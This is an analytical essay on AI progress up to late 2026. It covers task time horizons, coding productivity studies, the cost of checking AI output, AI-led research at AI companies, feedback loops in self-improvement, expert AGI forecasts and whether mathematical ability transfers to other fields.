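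For most employers, a worker who fails half the time is not much use. If a model fails at a constant rate as a task goes on, its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon. It then finishes 80% of tasks of length $0.32h$ and 99% of tasks of length $0.0145h$. With a 12-hour horizon, those lengths are just under four hours and about ten minutes.

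METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports a wider gap, with 80% horizons about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, not a third. Length alone therefore doesn't determine which tasks a model fails. Models fail some short tasks and finish some long ones, and this unevenness is the part of Ruthenis's account that has held up best.

The unevenness has not stopped the dependable range from growing, though. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that 80% horizons were doubling every 4.2 months. If they stay at a fifth of the 50% horizons, they trail them by

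$$4.2 \times \log_2 5 \approx 9.8 \text{ months}.$$

If a model can do a task of this kind half the time, its successors can do it four times out of five less than a year later.

Ruthenis objected that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work, and METR itself lists such differences. A test task states its goal, involves no other people, and can be scored automatically. An ordinary office project may have none of these features, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day and a half of someone's job.

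### More code, few more releases

Studies of actual use show smaller gains. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports.

A bottleneck could produce figures like these. Suppose that writing code takes a share $s$ of the work behind a release and that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast. Releases then rise by a factor of

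$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/2.8}.$$

This equals 1.3 when $s$ is about 0.36. If the rest of the work stayed as slow as before, even instant coding could raise releases by only 56%. The calculation is rough because 180% is the top of a range and more activity doesn't always mean faster progress, since some of the extra code may be unnecessary.

The lack of growth in downloads is harder to attribute to a bottleneck in development. People have limited time for new software, however easy it is to make, and the extra releases may also have been less useful than the old ones.

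Company earnings show a similar pattern. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey reports that 40% of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on their earnings stayed at 37%. Because that figure counts firms, it would stay flat even if the effect doubled at every firm that already had one. Competition can also lead firms to pass savings on to customers before those savings show up in earnings. Still, if agents were quickly transforming ordinary business, more firms would probably have reported an effect.

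Such counts are more reliable than people's impressions. In a METR trial from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. The tools in that trial predate the agents that changed Karpathy's mind, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' mistaken belief is still a reason to distrust testimonials, including recent ones.

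### Why spectacular and modest results coexist

Much of the contrast comes from the cost of checking. Suppose that an AI system does a task correctly with probability $p$, and that checking its work takes a fraction $c$ of the time a person would need to do the task from scratch. If the person checks every attempt and redoes the failures, the expected time is

$$c + (1 - p),$$

where 1 is the time without AI. The system saves time only if $p > c$. With an 80% success rate and a check that takes a tenth of the time, the work takes 0.3 of what it did. If the check takes 0.7 of the time, the saving shrinks to a tenth, and if it takes 0.9, the person would have been better off alone. Ruthenis described the last case from experience. On subjects he knew well, he found it quicker to write a report himself than to repair one from OpenAI's Deep Research tool.

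When a Lean kernel checks the proofs, $c$ is practically zero and a failed attempt wastes only computation, so a system that succeeds once in a hundred attempts can be worth running. The same system would be useless for processing invoices, which, like most paid work, depends on the typical attempt rather than the best of many. A single model can therefore be spectacular at mathematics and mediocre at most paid work without any change in its underlying ability.

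Researchers who use coding agents can quickly check an isolated experiment that ends in a graph, because a mistake in the code usually makes the graph look wrong. But in a large program that others must extend for years, a bad design may pass every test and only cause trouble later.

The gap between impressive performance and economic output may instead reflect delay, in which case it should close as firms adapt. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, and language models good enough to act as agents have existed for about a year. McKinsey's figures are mild evidence against quick adaptation, since the use of agents grew by half among large firms while the share of firms seeing an effect on earnings stayed the same. But a year is a short time for firms to reorganize, and they often pay for a reorganization well before they profit from it.

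If delay is the main obstacle, gains in output should spread to every kind of office work as firms gain experience, but if the main obstacle is the effort of checking, the gains should stay concentrated in work that is easy to check, even at experienced firms.

### AI research done by AI

AI research is a special case because it produces better AI. If AI does enough of this research, each improvement could speed up the next, as the open-ended view predicts.

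The companies' own measures are rising fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and no outsider has replicated them.

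OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI is aiming for a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

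These shares probably make AI's effect on the speed of research sound larger than it is. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go at most $1/0.74 \approx 1.35$ times as fast. The limit is 10 times at 90% and 20 times at 95%. Most of the possible speedup therefore comes from the last part of the work to be automated. That part probably includes deciding what to study and judging whether a result means anything, neither of which can be checked quickly.

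A speed-up also has to be large enough to sustain itself. Suppose that an improvement in AI leads, through faster research, to a further improvement $r$ times as large, which leads to another, and so on. The total is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-r} \quad \text{if } r < 1.$$

With $r = 0.5$, the loop doubles the original improvement and then fades. Growth continues without end only if $r$ is at least 1. Ideas tend to get harder to find, which lowers $r$, while automating a larger share of the work raises it. Cunningham and colleagues studied such loops in September 2026 and concluded that they were not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. This is evidence against the open-ended view for 2026, but weaker evidence for 2028, because the share of work that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

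### Surveys and forecasts

In a survey of experts published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every area. Someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect the same approaches to prove famous theorems. Developers have also added so much reinforcement learning and search that it is no longer clear which approaches count as current.

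In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when they expected AGI. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, so their two answers together imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by that year. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave a median date of 2047 under the same assumption.

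These dates look very late beside the events of the autumn, but they are for AI that outdoes a professional at the 90th percentile in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the slowest field. A forecaster who holds the recombination view could expect astonishing mathematics in 2026 and still answer 2050. However, the institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

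Superforecasters also gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The Riemann proof seems to have met that condition in November, unless the question required the Clay Institute's formal approval. This should make anyone who gave 50% five times as credible as before, relative to the superforecasters. It cannot show that the superforecasters were unreasonable, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

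### Lessons from the missed forecasts

Optimistic forecasts have also been inaccurate. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, described AI rapidly automating AI research. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project checked its own scenario and found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. AI companies' revenue was at about 80% of the prediction, but the estimated boost that AI gave to AI research was at only 17%.

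Forecasts of software ability, by contrast, have been too low. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a newsletter whose author now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months the author thought this much too conservative. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling Through 2026* (2026) revisited another January prediction, that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After AI proved dozens of theorems in the summer, the author first counted the prediction as wrong, then decided the result was more ambiguous. The prediction depended on authorship and refereeing as well as mathematics.

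Ruthenis mistook the weakness of agents in early 2025 for a lasting limit of language models. Much of that weakness was gone within a year, so a present weakness is poor evidence of a permanent one. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would speed up AI research far more than it did, although revenue and benchmark scores came closer to its scenario. Rising scores are therefore poor evidence that the research behind them is speeding up equally.

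The Argument reviewed predictions for 2025 and found that those based on general feelings about AI had done especially badly, such as the belief that AI could have no economic effect because it was unpleasant. Ruthenis, by contrast, wrote down a mechanism and dates, so readers can tell where he went wrong.

### Does mathematical skill carry over?

A famous proof may be weaker evidence of wide ability in an AI system than in a person. People who are brilliant at mathematics can usually learn other difficult things, but AI may reach the proof by a different route. A model can recall obscure theorems that no single person knows and can pursue hundreds of dead ends without tiring. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman told Scientific American that AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than people. These abilities would not help much in running a hospital or choosing a research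 topic.

Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* made a version of this argument in May, calling the unit-distance result impressive but not a radical break from the earlier trend. Experts had also noted that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need new insights that apply to other problems. The Riemann hypothesis result, six months later, was a proof, although how much insight it contains is still unclear.

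Simple mistakes are better evidence for the limits of transfer. *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* lists cases where models miscounted letters or gave wrong answers to variants of well-known riddles, tasks that would take a person a minute or two. If a model's ability were a single quantity, one with a time horizon of hours should hardly ever fail these tasks, yet each new model up to late 2025 failed some trick question of this kind. The particular examples go out of date quickly, and the essay claims only that the class of mistakes persists.

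Mathematical skill might still spread to other fields without any general ability, if people can turn problems in those fields into mathematics. The same essay imagines an industry in which testing a prototype takes six months and costs $50,000, but a complete mathematical description would let a model evaluate dozens a day for $1,000. The essay does not confidently name any such industry, except perhaps AI research itself. Writing an exact description of a factory or a disease is often the hardest part, and a proof about the wrong description is useless. If the recombination view is right, the next field to see impressive results should be one where somebody has just written such a description or built a fast check. Equally impressive results in a field with neither would be much harder to explain on that view.
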